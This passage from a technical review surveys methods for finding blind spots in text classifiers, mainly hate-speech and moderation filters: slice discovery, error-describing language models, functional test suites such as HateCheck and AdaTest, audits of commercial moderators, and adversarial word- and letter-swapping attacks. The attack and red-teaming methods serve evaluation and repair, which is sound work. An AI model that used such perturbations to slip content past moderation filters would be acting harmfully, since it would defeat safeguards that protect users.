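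Each search method could return ten groups of pictures. A group matched a blind spot if at least 80% of its pictures came from that blind spot, and a blind spot counted as found if its matching groups together covered at least 80% of it. The false discovery rate is the share of groups that matched no blind spot. One of the methods, the researchers' own PlaneSpot, compresses the classifier's embeddings into a two-dimensional map and clusters the pictures by their position on the map and the classifier's confidence.

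| Method | Blind spots found, shapes | False discoveries, shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

On real photographs, even the best method found less than half of the planted blind spots, although the researchers had lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%. They could not calculate false discoveries on these photographs, because a group that matches no planted blind spot may still be a real one.

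All the methods found a smaller share of the blind spots when a classifier had several, often because they merged two into one group. Most also did worse on narrowly defined blind spots. Both problems probably affect text as well. For example, a filter could easily miss both reclaimed slurs and quoted slurs, which are similar enough that a method could merge them.

These percentages do not carry over to natural blind spots in text classifiers, because text embeddings differ from image embeddings and a planted blind spot where the classifier is almost always wrong is easier to find than a natural one where it is wrong 30% of the time. The ranking of the methods also changes between benchmarks. PlaneSpot came first here but last of four methods on the benchmark in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, whose own method came first. d'Eon and colleagues suspect that the Spotlight did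 poorly in the Domino experiments because of badly chosen settings. A customer has little basis for choosing among the methods when each new one comes first in the test its designers ran.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Even a good group is useful only if somebody can describe it correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of 20 photographs to 15 computer science students. Some groups came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of errors. The students gave 180 descriptions of where they thought the model failed.

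The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description, whether or not the model had classified them correctly. They found at least 15 photographs for 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that type of object in general. 73% of the descriptions of Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

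Descriptions that fitted their group well were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups. This is probably because these methods favour errors, so they can return a coherent group of errors from a kind of picture that the model usually gets right, such as the zebras with people.

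*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) uses slice discovery to generate hypotheses for this reason, and checks each one on all the texts that fit the description. For example, land birds on water are one of the "known error slices" in the bird pictures used in the CB-SLICE experiments, but the model got about 80% of them right.

Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups. Reviews might cause even more disagreement, because a person can take in 20 photographs at a glance but has to read 20 reviews one by one. d'Eon and colleagues resorted to counting words. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with text, so the 73% may not hold for text.

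### High-error groups that arise by chance

A search through many groups will find some with high error rates even if the classifier has no blind spots. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 10% of texts at random, and a program sorts 2,000 validation texts into 100 groups of 20 by similarity. The average group has two errors, but each group has about a 4% chance of containing five or more, so around four groups will have an error rate of at least 25%. A reader will easily find a theme in each of these groups because the program put similar texts together.

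Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) gives the usual illustration, in which 100 tests at a significance level of 0.05 produce about five false findings. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests. In the example, a group would then need eight errors out of 20 to count as a blind spot. That eliminates nearly all the false findings, but a real blind spot with an error rate of 30% would reach eight errors less than a quarter of the time.

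The Bonferroni correction also requires the analyst to set the number of tests in advance, and an analyst who keeps exploring does not know that number. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) instead uses a method called alpha-investing. The analyst starts with an allowance for false findings. Each test uses up some of it, and each significant result adds to it.

Neither remedy suits the Spotlight well, because it can stop anywhere in the final layer and there is no obvious number of tests to correct for. Its minimum size gives some protection. If errors are random and make up 10% of the data, the error rate in a group of 1,000 texts typically differs from 10% by only about one percentage point, though the worst of many such groups will be further off. Error rates in groups of 20 vary far more.

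Testing groups on fresh data solves the problem more directly. *SubROC* (2025) splits the labelled data in two, searches one part for groups and tests them on the other. It compares each group with 1,000 random subsets of the second part that have the same size and mix of classes. Matching the classes matters for hate speech, because a filter that often misses hateful pages will do badly on any group with many of them, whatever else the pages have in common. *SubROC* still corrects for the number of groups it tests, but this is usually far smaller than the number it searched.

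In the example, the analyst would test four suspicious groups by labelling 100 new texts of each kind. If the first results were due to chance, each new sample should contain about ten errors, and finding 25 in one sample would be extremely unlikely. The new texts must match the group's description, and the analyst must choose them without looking at the classifier's answers.

The SEAL results show why the original data is not good enough for this check. The 11 reviews of waterfront businesses apparently included three errors. At the overall error rate of 5%, a single group of 11 chosen in advance would have three or more errors less than 2% of the time, but SEAL did not choose the group in advance. The 574 club reviews are harder to dismiss as chance, since about 57 were wrong, against an expected 29. However, these 57 include the errors that led to the name "club reviews". If those errors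 came from one cluster of 24, the error rate among the other 550 reviews is only 6%. The classifier's error rate on club reviews is overstated with those 24 included and understated without them, so only new club reviews could settle whether it has a blind spot for them.

Fresh data does not protect against wrong labels. If the ratings contradict the text in a certain kind of review, they probably will in the new sample too, and the test will confirm the group as a blind spot even though the classifier is right. Somebody therefore still has to read the reviews to check whether the labels are wrong.

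## Language models that describe errors and write tests

Slice discovery groups misclassified texts, but somebody still has to work out what the texts in each group have in common. A language model can write a description of what they share. It can also write new texts to test a suspected weakness, so a search can begin without a dataset, as long as somebody labels the new texts correctly.

### Describing a cluster and checking the description

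When Rajani and colleagues had GPT-3 name clusters of errors, the larger clusters got vague names. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) uses a second language model to check each description. The method starts from a labelled validation set, which was as large as the training set in the paper's experiments, but nobody has to sort the errors by type.

1. The program clusters the validation texts by their embeddings and keeps the clusters in which the classifier errs more often than it does overall. A cluster usually has 10 to 60 texts.
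2. One language model, the explainer (GPT-3.5), reads the texts in a cluster and describes them in a sentence.
3. Another, the evaluator (Mixtral), reads texts from inside and outside the cluster one at a time and answers yes or no to whether the description fits.
4. If the description fits more than 80% of the texts inside and less than 20% of those outside, the program accepts it. Otherwise the explainer gets the outside texts that it wrongly covers and rewrites it, up to five times.

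One cluster came from AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. It included articles on a federal judge striking down a Pennsylvania law on blocking websites, on who may regulate internet phone services, and on cable companies' opposition to public broadband. In the first description, science and technology articles "discuss legal and regulatory challenges" in the internet and technology sectors. In the final one, such issues "are debated in various news articles". Menon and Srivastava consider the idea of debate more precise, but a developer would learn much the same from either description, namely that the classifier has trouble with technology stories about law, perhaps because their vocabulary resembles that of business or world news.

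The evaluator compares the cluster with other texts, not the errors with the correct predictions. A cluster with an above-average error rate may contain many texts that the classifier gets right, and the description covers those too. The 20% limit is also loose. Suppose a validation set of 1,500 texts has a cluster of 40. A description that fits 33 texts in the cluster and 290 outside it would pass, although about nine-tenths of the texts it fits lie outside the cluster.

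Some descriptions may be poor. One cluster of tweets about the pandemic was described as "Combatting price gouging and inflated prices during the COVID-19 crisis". The paper prints three tweets from the cluster. One asks whether Australia's central bank has lost control of the economy, one denies that people on social assistance face extra costs, and one links to a criticism of rationing food instead of raising its price. None of the three is about combatting price gouging, though other tweets in the cluster may be.

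### What retraining gained

Menon and Srivastava used the descriptions to repair two classifiers, DistilBERT and the larger RoBERTa. GPT-3.5 wrote new texts to fit each description, and the researchers added them to the training data and retrained the classifier. The tasks were AG News, TREC (sorting questions into six types), and classifying the sentiment of tweets about Covid. The table shows DistilBERT's accuracy in per cent after adding 1,000 texts. For the keyword version, which roughly follows earlier work by Hua and colleagues, GPT-3.5 listed keywords for each dataset and the program matched each cluster to one keyword.

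| Basis for the added texts | TREC | AG News | Covid tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 58.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Example texts only | 78.0 | 80.7 | 48.1 |
| Keywords | 75.7 | 80.8 | 49.3 |
| First description | 79.0 | 81.0 | 48.6 |
| Refined description | 79.2 | 83.4 | 49.1 |

The refined descriptions had a clear lead only on AG News, and keywords did slightly better on the Covid tweets. With 500 added texts, the lead on AG News disappeared (80.4% with refined descriptions, 80.5% with keywords).

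Most of the large gain on TREC came from adding texts of any kind, and the training settings suggest why. The learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, was set to rise over the first 600 steps. But 2,000 texts in batches of 32, read three times, give only about 190 steps, so the original classifier had barely begun to learn. Adding 1,000 texts also gave the classifier more steps at a higher rate. Some of the original errors may therefore have come from unfinished training. According to the paper, accuracy was measured on the validation set, which also supplied the errors, so the gains on new texts could be smaller.

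Refining the descriptions mattered less when a stronger model wrote them. With GPT-4, accuracy on AG News was 86.4% using the first version of the descriptions and 86.9% using the refined version. On TREC, the first version did better, at 81.1% compared with 79.6%. The embeddings mattered more than the refinement, as forming the clusters with an older embedding model cut accuracy on TREC from 79.2% to 68.2%.

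The descriptions can also help find errors in unlabelled text. Mixtral picks out the texts that fit a description, and people label them. On TREC and the Covid tweets, labelling these texts improved the classifier more than labelling random ones. Labelling the least confident predictions, known as uncertainty sampling, usually worked better still, especially with few labels, and those texts had a much higher error rate than the ones closest to a description. Uncertainty sampling usually has this advantage, but the errors it finds are known unknowns. Menon and Srivastava did not count confident errors separately, so it is unclear whether descriptions are better at finding those.

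In one study, 24 paid workers judged whether new texts belonged to a cluster after seeing either a description of the cluster or examples from it. Those given a description were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those given examples, and both groups took about the same time. The study did not test whether the classifier does badly on most texts that fit the description. Students who described groups of photographs for Johnson and colleagues often made mistakes on this point.

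### Describing errors by word combinations

*Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) presents PREMISE, a program that looks for combinations of words that are more common among a classifier's errors than among its correct predictions. It describes errors without having a language model write anything, but it needs a set of texts with each prediction marked right or wrong, so it also depends on labelled data. For example, if a system that answers questions about pictures mostly fails when a question contains both "how" and "many", it probably has trouble counting. The word "ducks" may be frequent among the errors too, but if it is as common in the correct cases, it doesn't explain the errors.

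PREMISE chooses the patterns that give the shortest complete record of the data, a principle called minimum description length. As a simplified example, suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Recording which ones takes about 469 bits. If 100 questions contain "how" and "many" and 60 of those have wrong answers, recording the errors separately for questions with and without the pattern takes about 97 + 236 = 333 bits. The pattern saves 136 bits, so it is worth keeping if describing it takes fewer bits than that. A second pattern that covers the same errors would save almost nothing, which keeps the list short. Several rival methods that Hedderich and colleagues tested returned thousands of patterns when the data contained only a few.

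PREMISE found that a real system for answering questions about pictures had trouble with counting, colours, positions and reading signs. PREMISE also found patterns among the correct answers that pointed to faults in the test. The recorded answer to questions about the time on a clock was usually "unknown word", so the system was marked correct when it failed to tell the time.

Anyone can check a word pattern by searching for the words, but checking a sentence-long description like those in DISCERN takes a reader or another model. However, PREMISE could describe the AG News cluster only through words such as "judge" and "ruling", and it would struggle with sarcasm. Menon and Srivastava's comparison with keywords does not settle which approach is better, because GPT-3.5 generated their keywords from the dataset's subject, while PREMISE extracts its patterns from the errors.

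### Tests that people write by hand

Both methods can describe only errors that occur in the validation set. Functional tests avoid this limit by using texts written to check one capability at a time. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) took the idea from software engineering and built CheckList, a tool that helps people plan such tests and produce many of them. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many errors as those without it.

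*HateCheck* applies the method to hate speech. Its researchers interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate and reviewed earlier work, which gave them 59 candidate capabilities, of which they kept 29. Every sentence that tests a given capability has the same true label, fixed in advance. For example, "I hate" followed by the name of a protected group is hateful, and "I love" followed by the same name is not.

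Five trained annotators read each of the 3,901 sentences, and at least four agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of them. The researchers removed the rest, along with every sentence from the same templates, which left 3,728. The labels are reliable partly because the suite avoids the hardest cases, including humour, which the researchers left out because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

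Google's Perspective flagged every direct threat but correctly classified only 15.6% of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it and 3.8% of negated sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die". SiftNinja, another commercial filter, got 96.2% of the negated sentences right, but only because it flagged so little, including just 4.5% of the direct threats. This is why the suite pairs hateful sentences with similar harmless ones.

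Someone has to think of each capability to test, and some don't carry over to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent.

### Tests proposed by a language model

In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), a language model proposes tests and a person judges them. The tool, AdaTest, needs no existing dataset. The tester starts with a few texts and an expectation for each, for example that a sentiment classifier should not call "I am a racial minority" negative. The classifier may pass all these first tests.

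The program puts about seven of the tests into a prompt, and GPT-3 generates 25 to 150 similar texts. The program runs these through the classifier and ranks them by how badly they fail, often measured by the classifier's confidence in the unwanted class. The tester reads only the top few, rejects those whose expected result is wrong and groups the rest into topics. The program then uses the accepted tests in the next prompt, with the worst failures towards the end, where they influence GPT-3 most.

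One tester was looking for complaints that a commercial sentiment classifier would call positive. The tester started with "This is not good", for which the classifier's confidence in "positive" was 0. The tester then accepted one suggestion after another, reaching "I didn't think the pizza was any good" (0.28), a similar remark about Thai escargot (0.6) and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" (0.94). The last is an unknown unknown, only a few steps from a sentence that the classifier labelled correctly.

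The tester decides the correct labels, but only for texts that the classifier seems to get wrong, which saves a great deal of reading. Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* (2022) points out that the accepted tests are in effect labelled data and can be used to repair the classifier.

In the first experiment, ten people with a background in machine learning tested a commercial sentiment classifier and the text completions of GPT-2, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. In the second, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that Perspective would flag as toxic. They wrote their own for five minutes and then used AdaTest for ten, which raised the number of failures per minute about tenfold. Because AdaTest always came second, some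 of the improvement may come from practice, though Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that this accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most.

Failures per minute is a count of errors, so Bansal and Weld's criticism of such counts applies to it, although the researchers removed near-duplicates. The tool is good at producing variations on one theme. It also led testers to new kinds of text, but the researchers did not measure how many separate blind spots the testers found.

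The Perspective experiment also shows how much a label can depend on who gives it. Half the testers were progressive and half conservative, and each wrote statements for both sides. Other participants then judged whether they could see themselves posting the statements written for their own side. They accepted statements by people who shared their politics about twice as often as statements by people from the other side. A company that wants to know which harmless posts its filter blocks therefore needs testers from the groups that write those posts.

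In one case study, a classifier spotted tasks in emails and meeting notes. Its developers had already tested it with CheckList and retrained it on texts from GPT-3. Two of them used AdaTest for an hour and found many new errors, including some of a kind they thought they had fixed. One then spent about three hours alternating between retraining and testing. On two new datasets, the classifier's F1 was 77.3% and 76.5%, compared with 65.6% and 66.0% after the earlier repairs.

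Testing has to be repeated because a repair often causes new errors. After training on neutral statements about immigration, a sentiment classifier began calling almost everything about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". Another round of tests exposed this error, which the researchers could then correct with further examples.

### How people use such tools

In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues extended AdaTest so that testers could request texts in plain language and mark a result as "not sure". Six industry practitioners used it for half an hour each. Three tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier, and the other three tested a question-answering program built on GPT-3.

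The testers found an average of 0.83 failures per minute. This is within the range of 0.6 to 2 reported earlier for AdaTest, although the earlier testers had narrower topics to explore. On the sentiment classifier, each tester found about 28 failures, 80% of which came from the language model's suggestions. The six testers created 27 topics of their own, and only two of these overlapped. A single tester is therefore likely to miss most of what a group would find.

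Testers also tended to look only for evidence that supported their suspicions. One suspected a bias against Mormons and asked for sentences about religious people that showed it, but not for comparable sentences without it. Two others who thought GPT-3 could not do arithmetic didn't save the tests it passed. Rastogi and colleagues found that this made systematic failures harder to identify. AdaTest's ranking probably encourages the habit by putting likely failures at the top of the list.

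In other cases, the testers could not decide whether the classifier was right, such as whether it should call "She is a single mother who is working to support her children" positive. When the classifier called a sentence about a man on parole negative, they counted it as a failure, presumably because the sentence only states a fact, but another tester could reasonably disagree.

### When the instruction gives the wrong label

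Paying people to label every text is expensive, so many projects take each label from the instruction used to produce the text, as in a hand-written suite. *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write tests for 24 of the capabilities in *HateCheck*, leaving out those about misspelling. A text counts as hateful if the instruction asked for strong negative emotions about a group, and as harmless if it asked for neutral facts. A second language model checked whether each text matched its instruction, and removing those that did not left 4,731 of the 5,874 texts.

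Jin and colleagues then had people judge the texts about trans people and those that targeted no protected group. The intended label was correct for 91.5% of the texts before filtering and 92.7% after it. An expert judged that 88.6% of the filtered texts tested the intended capability. Crowd workers judged that 78.6% did, though they agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance.

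Some generated tests clearly fail to follow their instructions. Asked to reclaim a slur, GPT-3.5 wrote "I love being a proud trans individual!", which contains no slur. Passing this sentence doesn't show how a filter treats reclaimed slurs, so a missed instruction can hide a blind spot. A request for abuse of a group without legal protection, such as a profession, produced a call to eradicate heterosexuals. The test suite labels this harmless, although *HateCheck* counts sexual orientation among the protected characteristics, so a filter that correctly flags it fails the test.

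When a classifier is accurate, even a small share of wrong labels can produce most of its apparent errors. Suppose 7% of 1,000 generated tests have the wrong label, and the classifier is right on 95% of texts, whether or not they are labelled correctly. It makes about 47 real errors on the 930 correctly labelled tests. It also classifies about 67 of the 70 mislabelled tests correctly, and these are counted as errors because its answers don't match the labels. Nearly six in ten apparent errors are therefore false alarms. *AEON* (2022), which presents a method for judging the quality of generated tests, also identifies poor tests as a cause of false alarms. If the generator repeatedly misinterprets one instruction, the false alarms will have a common theme and look like a blind spot.

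A person who reads the tests that a language model writes can remove the faulty ones, but AdaTest's ranking can put those first. For example, GPT-3 once generated "I'm tired of being silenced" as a text that a sentiment classifier should not call negative. A good classifier will confidently call it negative, so the faulty test gets a high failure score.

### Generated texts and real ones

A generated test can have the right label and still differ from what people write online. Jin and colleagues ran HateBERT, a hate-speech detector, on both generated and template-based tests. HateBERT did worse on the generated tests for ten of the 13 capabilities that involve hateful text. The gap was as much as 30 percentage points for hate in a second clause, hate expressed by negating something positive, and hate in the form of a question. GPT-3.5 often wrote politely worded hate without slurs or profanity,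 and HateBERT missed it, a real weakness that the template-based tests had mostly not revealed.

On harmless text, HateBERT did worse on the hand-written tests than on the generated ones for seven of the 11 capabilities. It predicted hate more often across the hand-written suite, whatever the true label. A developer who used only the generated tests would therefore have underestimated how often the detector wrongly flags harmless posts.

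Becker and colleagues found that hate-speech detectors did much worse on human-written samples than on text from language models. High accuracy on generated tests is therefore weak evidence that a filter works on ordinary posts. The researchers also used a language model to label their extended test set. They suggest that OpenAI's moderation service did well on that set because both the service and the labelling relied on OpenAI models. Any error the two share would count as a correct answer.

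### Recent searches of moderation classifiers

Newer systems can run the whole search automatically. *ProbeLLM* (2026) generates new tests from a seed dataset, using an upper confidence bound to choose between macro and micro modes, presumably a broad search and a local one. It clusters the failures and has a language model summarise each cluster. For texts at the edge of a cluster, it also gives the language model the nearest test that the target passed, so that the summary can separate failures from successes. DISCERN does not do this. *ProbeAgent* (2026) extends the approach to AI agents.

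Both look for failures in language models and agents, not in text classifiers. *ProbeLLM* decides whether an answer is a failure by comparing it with the true one,

fail(*x*) = 1 if the verifier rejects *f*(*x*) given *y*\*(*x*), and 0 otherwise,

where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to test *x* and *y*\*(*x*) is the true answer. A program can often work out the true answer to an arithmetic problem, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate whether a new post is hateful. This may be why recent audits of moderation classifiers still use texts that people have collected or written, and why no published search driven by a current language model seems to report how many blind spots it found in one.

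The audits find large blind spots. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three open language models as hate-speech classifiers on the *HateCheck* sentences, using several definitions of hate speech. The table gives average error rates.

| Kind of text | Llama 3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes hate to condemn it (harmless) | 94% | 77% | 85% |
| Refers to hate to condemn it (harmless) | 80% | 42% | 69% |
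| Abuse of an individual, not as a group member (not hate speech) | 62% | 34% | 44% |
| Hate with extra spaces between letters | 8% | 33% | 25% |

Perspective failed on 84% of the first kind in 2020, so replacing an older filter with a language model did not remove this blind spot.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, using texts from four existing datasets. The services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. They wrongly flagged replies that oppose hate, reclaimed slurs, and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. All five also missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, though OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. Outsiders can carry out such an audit without access to the services' inner workings,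 but it covers only the kinds of text in the datasets.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems, along with Perspective, which Google is retiring, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. For each post, at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. None of the systems reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Systems built for moderation were not consistently better than general ones.

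These results may exaggerate how often the systems fail in practice. Nearly half of the posts come from the collection by Vidgen and colleagues, whose annotators wrote texts to fool a classifier. The community members also assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, which a filter cannot determine from the text alone. For two of the moderation systems, any warning counted as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, even if something else in the post had triggered it.

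Chance and Chang also tried to correct the errors by adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. A developer who adds a description of a blind spot to the prompt therefore can't assume that this will remove it, and has to test the classifier again.

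## People and language models compared on one task

Developers can also try to remove a blind spot by retraining the classifier on new examples of the texts it gets wrong. To compare people with a language model, Lippmann and colleagues at Delft University of Technology asked 168 online workers and GPT-3.5 to explain a classifier's confident errors and write new training texts based on the explanations. They then retrained the classifier and counted the confident errors that remained.

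### From one error to new training texts

The method starts from a labelled validation set. To get more errors than the set contains, a program alters its texts until the classifier changes its answer. One attack, TextFooler, replaces the words that matter most to the classifier with near-synonyms. The other, DeepWordBug, changes letters inside words. Chen describes how it chooses the words, using the score

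[*F*(*x*₁…*x*ᵢ) − *F*(*x*₁…*x*ᵢ₋₁)] + *λ*[*F*(*x*ᵢ…*x*ₙ) − *F*(*x*ᵢ₊₁…*x*ₙ)],

where *F* is the classifier's output for part of a text. The first bracket measures how much word *i* changes the output when it follows the words before it, and the second how much it changes the output when it precedes the words after it. *λ* sets the weight of the second.

The attacks are meant to preserve meaning, so each altered text keeps its original label. A person or GPT-3.5 then does three things.

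- In abstraction, they compare the original text with the altered one and suggest a general reason for the error.
- In extrapolation, they suggest a different pattern on the same topic that might also cause errors.
- In generation, they write one new text for each of these hypotheses and give it a label.

The paper's example is a hostile film review that criticises the "haphazard" use of footage of highways and planes. The attack changed "haphazard" to "thoughtless", and the classifier got the review wrong.

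| Step | Worker | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | "Haphazard" can be intentional, but "thoughtless" suggests unwillingness | "Thoughtless" may change how the director's skill comes across |
| Text for it | Scenes that felt "slapped together with no care at all" | An invented film whose stock footage "feels thoughtless" |
| Extrapolation | Replacing "bad" with "evil" could cause an error | The word "hypocrite" may have caused the error |
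| Text for it | Computer effects that were "straight up evil" | An invented film whose hero is "a true hypocrite" |

Both abstractions are about what the words mean to a reader, and neither explains why a classifier would treat "thoughtless" as a good sign. A simpler explanation is that "haphazard" had a strong negative weight and "thoughtless" a weak one. The extrapolation from GPT-3.5 is odd, because "hypocrite" does not appear in the printed part of the review. The text written for it mostly describes a character, so it is hard to classify as a positive or negative review.

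The example may also combine several errors. *Illuminating Blind Spots* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the same two extrapolations after different abstractions, one about replacing "bad" with "wicked" and the other about replacing "appalling" with "horrifying".

Automatic checks removed entries shorter than 40 characters and new texts that differed too much from the training data. These checks can't detect a wrong label, and the paper doesn't mention anyone else checking them. It also doesn't report how many of the new texts the original classifier got wrong, which would have been the most direct evidence that the hypotheses were right and would have taken almost no effort to collect.

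### How the comparison worked

The researchers tested two classifiers, BERT and the much larger Llama 2 7B, on three tasks. The classifiers had to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing (paraphrase), whether a film review is positive (sentiment), and whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (inference). The new texts amounted to 2% of each training set, or 73 texts for paraphrase, 500 for sentiment and 2,095 for inference. Half came from abstraction and half from extrapolation.

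As a baseline, the researchers added altered texts that had fooled the classifier, with their correct labels, up to the same 2% limit. This relabelling needs no explanations or new writing. They then attacked the test texts and counted the errors the classifier made with a confidence of at least 0.65.

People saw two worked examples, while GPT-3.5 was given none because examples tended to make its texts too similar. The printed instructions for the film-review survey introduce the task as sentiment analysis, but the worked examples mistakenly refer to a wrong label for "semantic similarity", which belongs to the paraphrase task. If participants saw this wording, it may have confused some of them.

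### Results

The table gives the number of confident errors on the attacked test texts.

| Task | Classifier | Attack | Original | Relabelling | GPT-3.5's texts | People's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | BERT | Words | 952 | 911 | 851 | 418 |
| Paraphrase | BERT | Letters | 936 | 898 | 882 | 802 |
| Paraphrase | Llama 2 | Words | 301 | 277 | 149 | 144 |
| Paraphrase | Llama 2 | Letters | 293 | 268 | 164 | 140 |
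| Sentiment | BERT | Words | 1,882 | 1,732 | 1,241 | 1,518 |
| Sentiment | BERT | Letters | 1,682 | 1,621 | 1,448 | 1,412 |
| Sentiment | Llama 2 | Words | 892 | 781 | 604 | 658 |
| Sentiment | Llama 2 | Letters | 810 | 742 | 689 | 702 |
| Inference | BERT | Words | 1,923 | 1,796 | 1,536 | 2,028 |
| Inference | BERT | Letters | 2,597 | 1,907 | 1,746 | 2,325 |
| Inference | Llama 2 | Words | 879 | 856 | 741 | 857 |
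| Inference | Llama 2 | Letters | 952 | 929 | 890 | 924 |

GPT-3.5's texts beat relabelling in all 12 settings, and people's texts did so in nine. People's texts did better than GPT-3.5's in all four paraphrase settings and worse in all four inference settings.

The size of GPT-3.5's overall lead depends on how the results are averaged. The introduction to the 2025 version of the paper reports that confident errors fell by 22.37% with GPT-3.5's texts and by 15.78% with people's. Adding up the error counts across settings gives similar figures, but this gives less weight to the paraphrase task, where people did best, because its test set is small and contributes less than a fifth of the original errors. The results section weights each setting equally and reports 23.43% and 21.68%, which reduces the lead from almost seven percentage points to less than two.

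The equal-weight average depends heavily on a single result, the fall from 952 to 418. Without that result, the averages would be about 25% for GPT-3.5 and 19% for people. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to chance.

Accuracy on unaltered texts fell after nearly every retraining, but only by about half a percentage point on average.

Lippmann and colleagues attribute people's poor results on the inference task to several participants who had not fully understood it. They also argue that a few very good answers can make up for many weak ones. In one altered text, "June 15" had become "John 15", and a worker recognised a reference to the Bible that GPT-3.5 missed. Lippmann and colleagues don't say which task this text came from. If it was one of the two sentences in a paraphrase pair, the change altered its meaning, and the classifier's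 new answer may have been correct.

### Cost

The human study cost $1,072, at $12 an hour, or about 40 cents per new text. GPT-3.5 produced the same number of hypotheses and texts for $46, or less than 2 cents per new text. Neither total includes the cost of labelling the validation set, which both methods need.

The budget for human participants pays for about 89 hours, which looks small for the amount of work. If participants wrote all 2,668 texts and a hypothesis for each, they had roughly a minute per text and a minute per hypothesis, including the time to read the original. Film reviews in the dataset average 230 words, which take about a minute to read. Either many answers were hurried or the participants did not write all the texts and hypotheses. In both cases, the study is a fair test of cheap crowd work but gives little evidence of what careful people could do.

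Some of the answers attributed to people may have come from a language model. Lippmann and colleagues noticed that a small minority of participants gave answers resembling ChatGPT's answers to the same task, but could not prove where they came from. This matters more here than in Beat the Machine because the aim is to compare people with a language model, whereas in Beat the Machine an error counts no matter who or what finds it.

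The comparison is a poor guide to how people would do against a language model today, because all the models date from 2023 or earlier and the 2025 version of the paper did not replace them. A current language model would probably explain errors better than GPT-3.5 and write more varied texts. *DISCERN*, for example, improved accuracy on news articles more when GPT-4 wrote the descriptions.

### What a lower count can show

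A drop in confident errors after retraining would be good evidence that a blind spot had been found, if nothing else could cause the drop. Lippmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because nobody knows where the natural blind spots are.

The researchers counted errors only on attacked texts. BERT classified about 95% of the unaltered film reviews correctly, so it made roughly 645 errors on 12,500 reviews, whatever its confidence. At least 65% of its 1,882 confident errors must therefore come from the attack. The results show how BERT handles swapped synonyms, but not whether it makes fewer confident errors on ordinary reviews.

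The attacks also limit which blind spots anyone could discover. Lippmann and colleagues concede that swapping synonyms and changing letters biases the explanations towards those kinds of error. Somebody who sees "haphazard" turn into "thoughtless" will naturally suggest a problem with synonyms, and is unlikely to suggest one with sarcasm or hatred of dwarves.

A general drop in confidence is another possible explanation. An attack stops as soon as the classifier's confidence in the wrong class passes 0.5 and its answer changes. The result counts as a confident error only if the last alteration raises that confidence to at least 0.65. If retraining lowers the classifier's confidence in general, fewer attacks will reach 0.65, even if just as many change the answer. Temperature scaling with *T* = 2, for example, would remove every error with a confidence between 0.65 and 0.77 from the count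 without changing any answers.

The appendix gives some support for this explanation. The table shows BERT's results under the word attack. Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that BERT still classifies correctly after the attack.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy under attack | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Original | 9.8% | 952 |
| Paraphrase | With GPT-3.5's texts | 17.4% | 851 |
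| Paraphrase | With people's texts | 13.0% | 418 |
| Sentiment | Original | 10.2% | 1,882 |
| Sentiment | With GPT-3.5's texts | 10.4% | 1,241 |
| Sentiment | With people's texts | 19.2% | 1,518 |
| Inference | Original | 8.9% | 1,923 |
| Inference | With GPT-3.5's texts | 11.7% | 1,536 |
| Inference | With people's texts | 14.9% | 2,028 |

On all three tasks, the texts that left BERT with fewer confident errors also left it easier to fool. The same is true in eight of the 12 settings overall. On film reviews, GPT-3.5's texts cut confident errors by a third but hardly changed accuracy under attack. The attack success rate, which the paper reports separately, rose from 88% to 93%, so BERT became slightly easier to fool by that measure. On paraphrases, people's texts raised accuracy under attack by only three points, and BERT still got about 1,500 of the 1,725 test pairs wrong. The share of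 errors that were confident fell from 61% to 28%.

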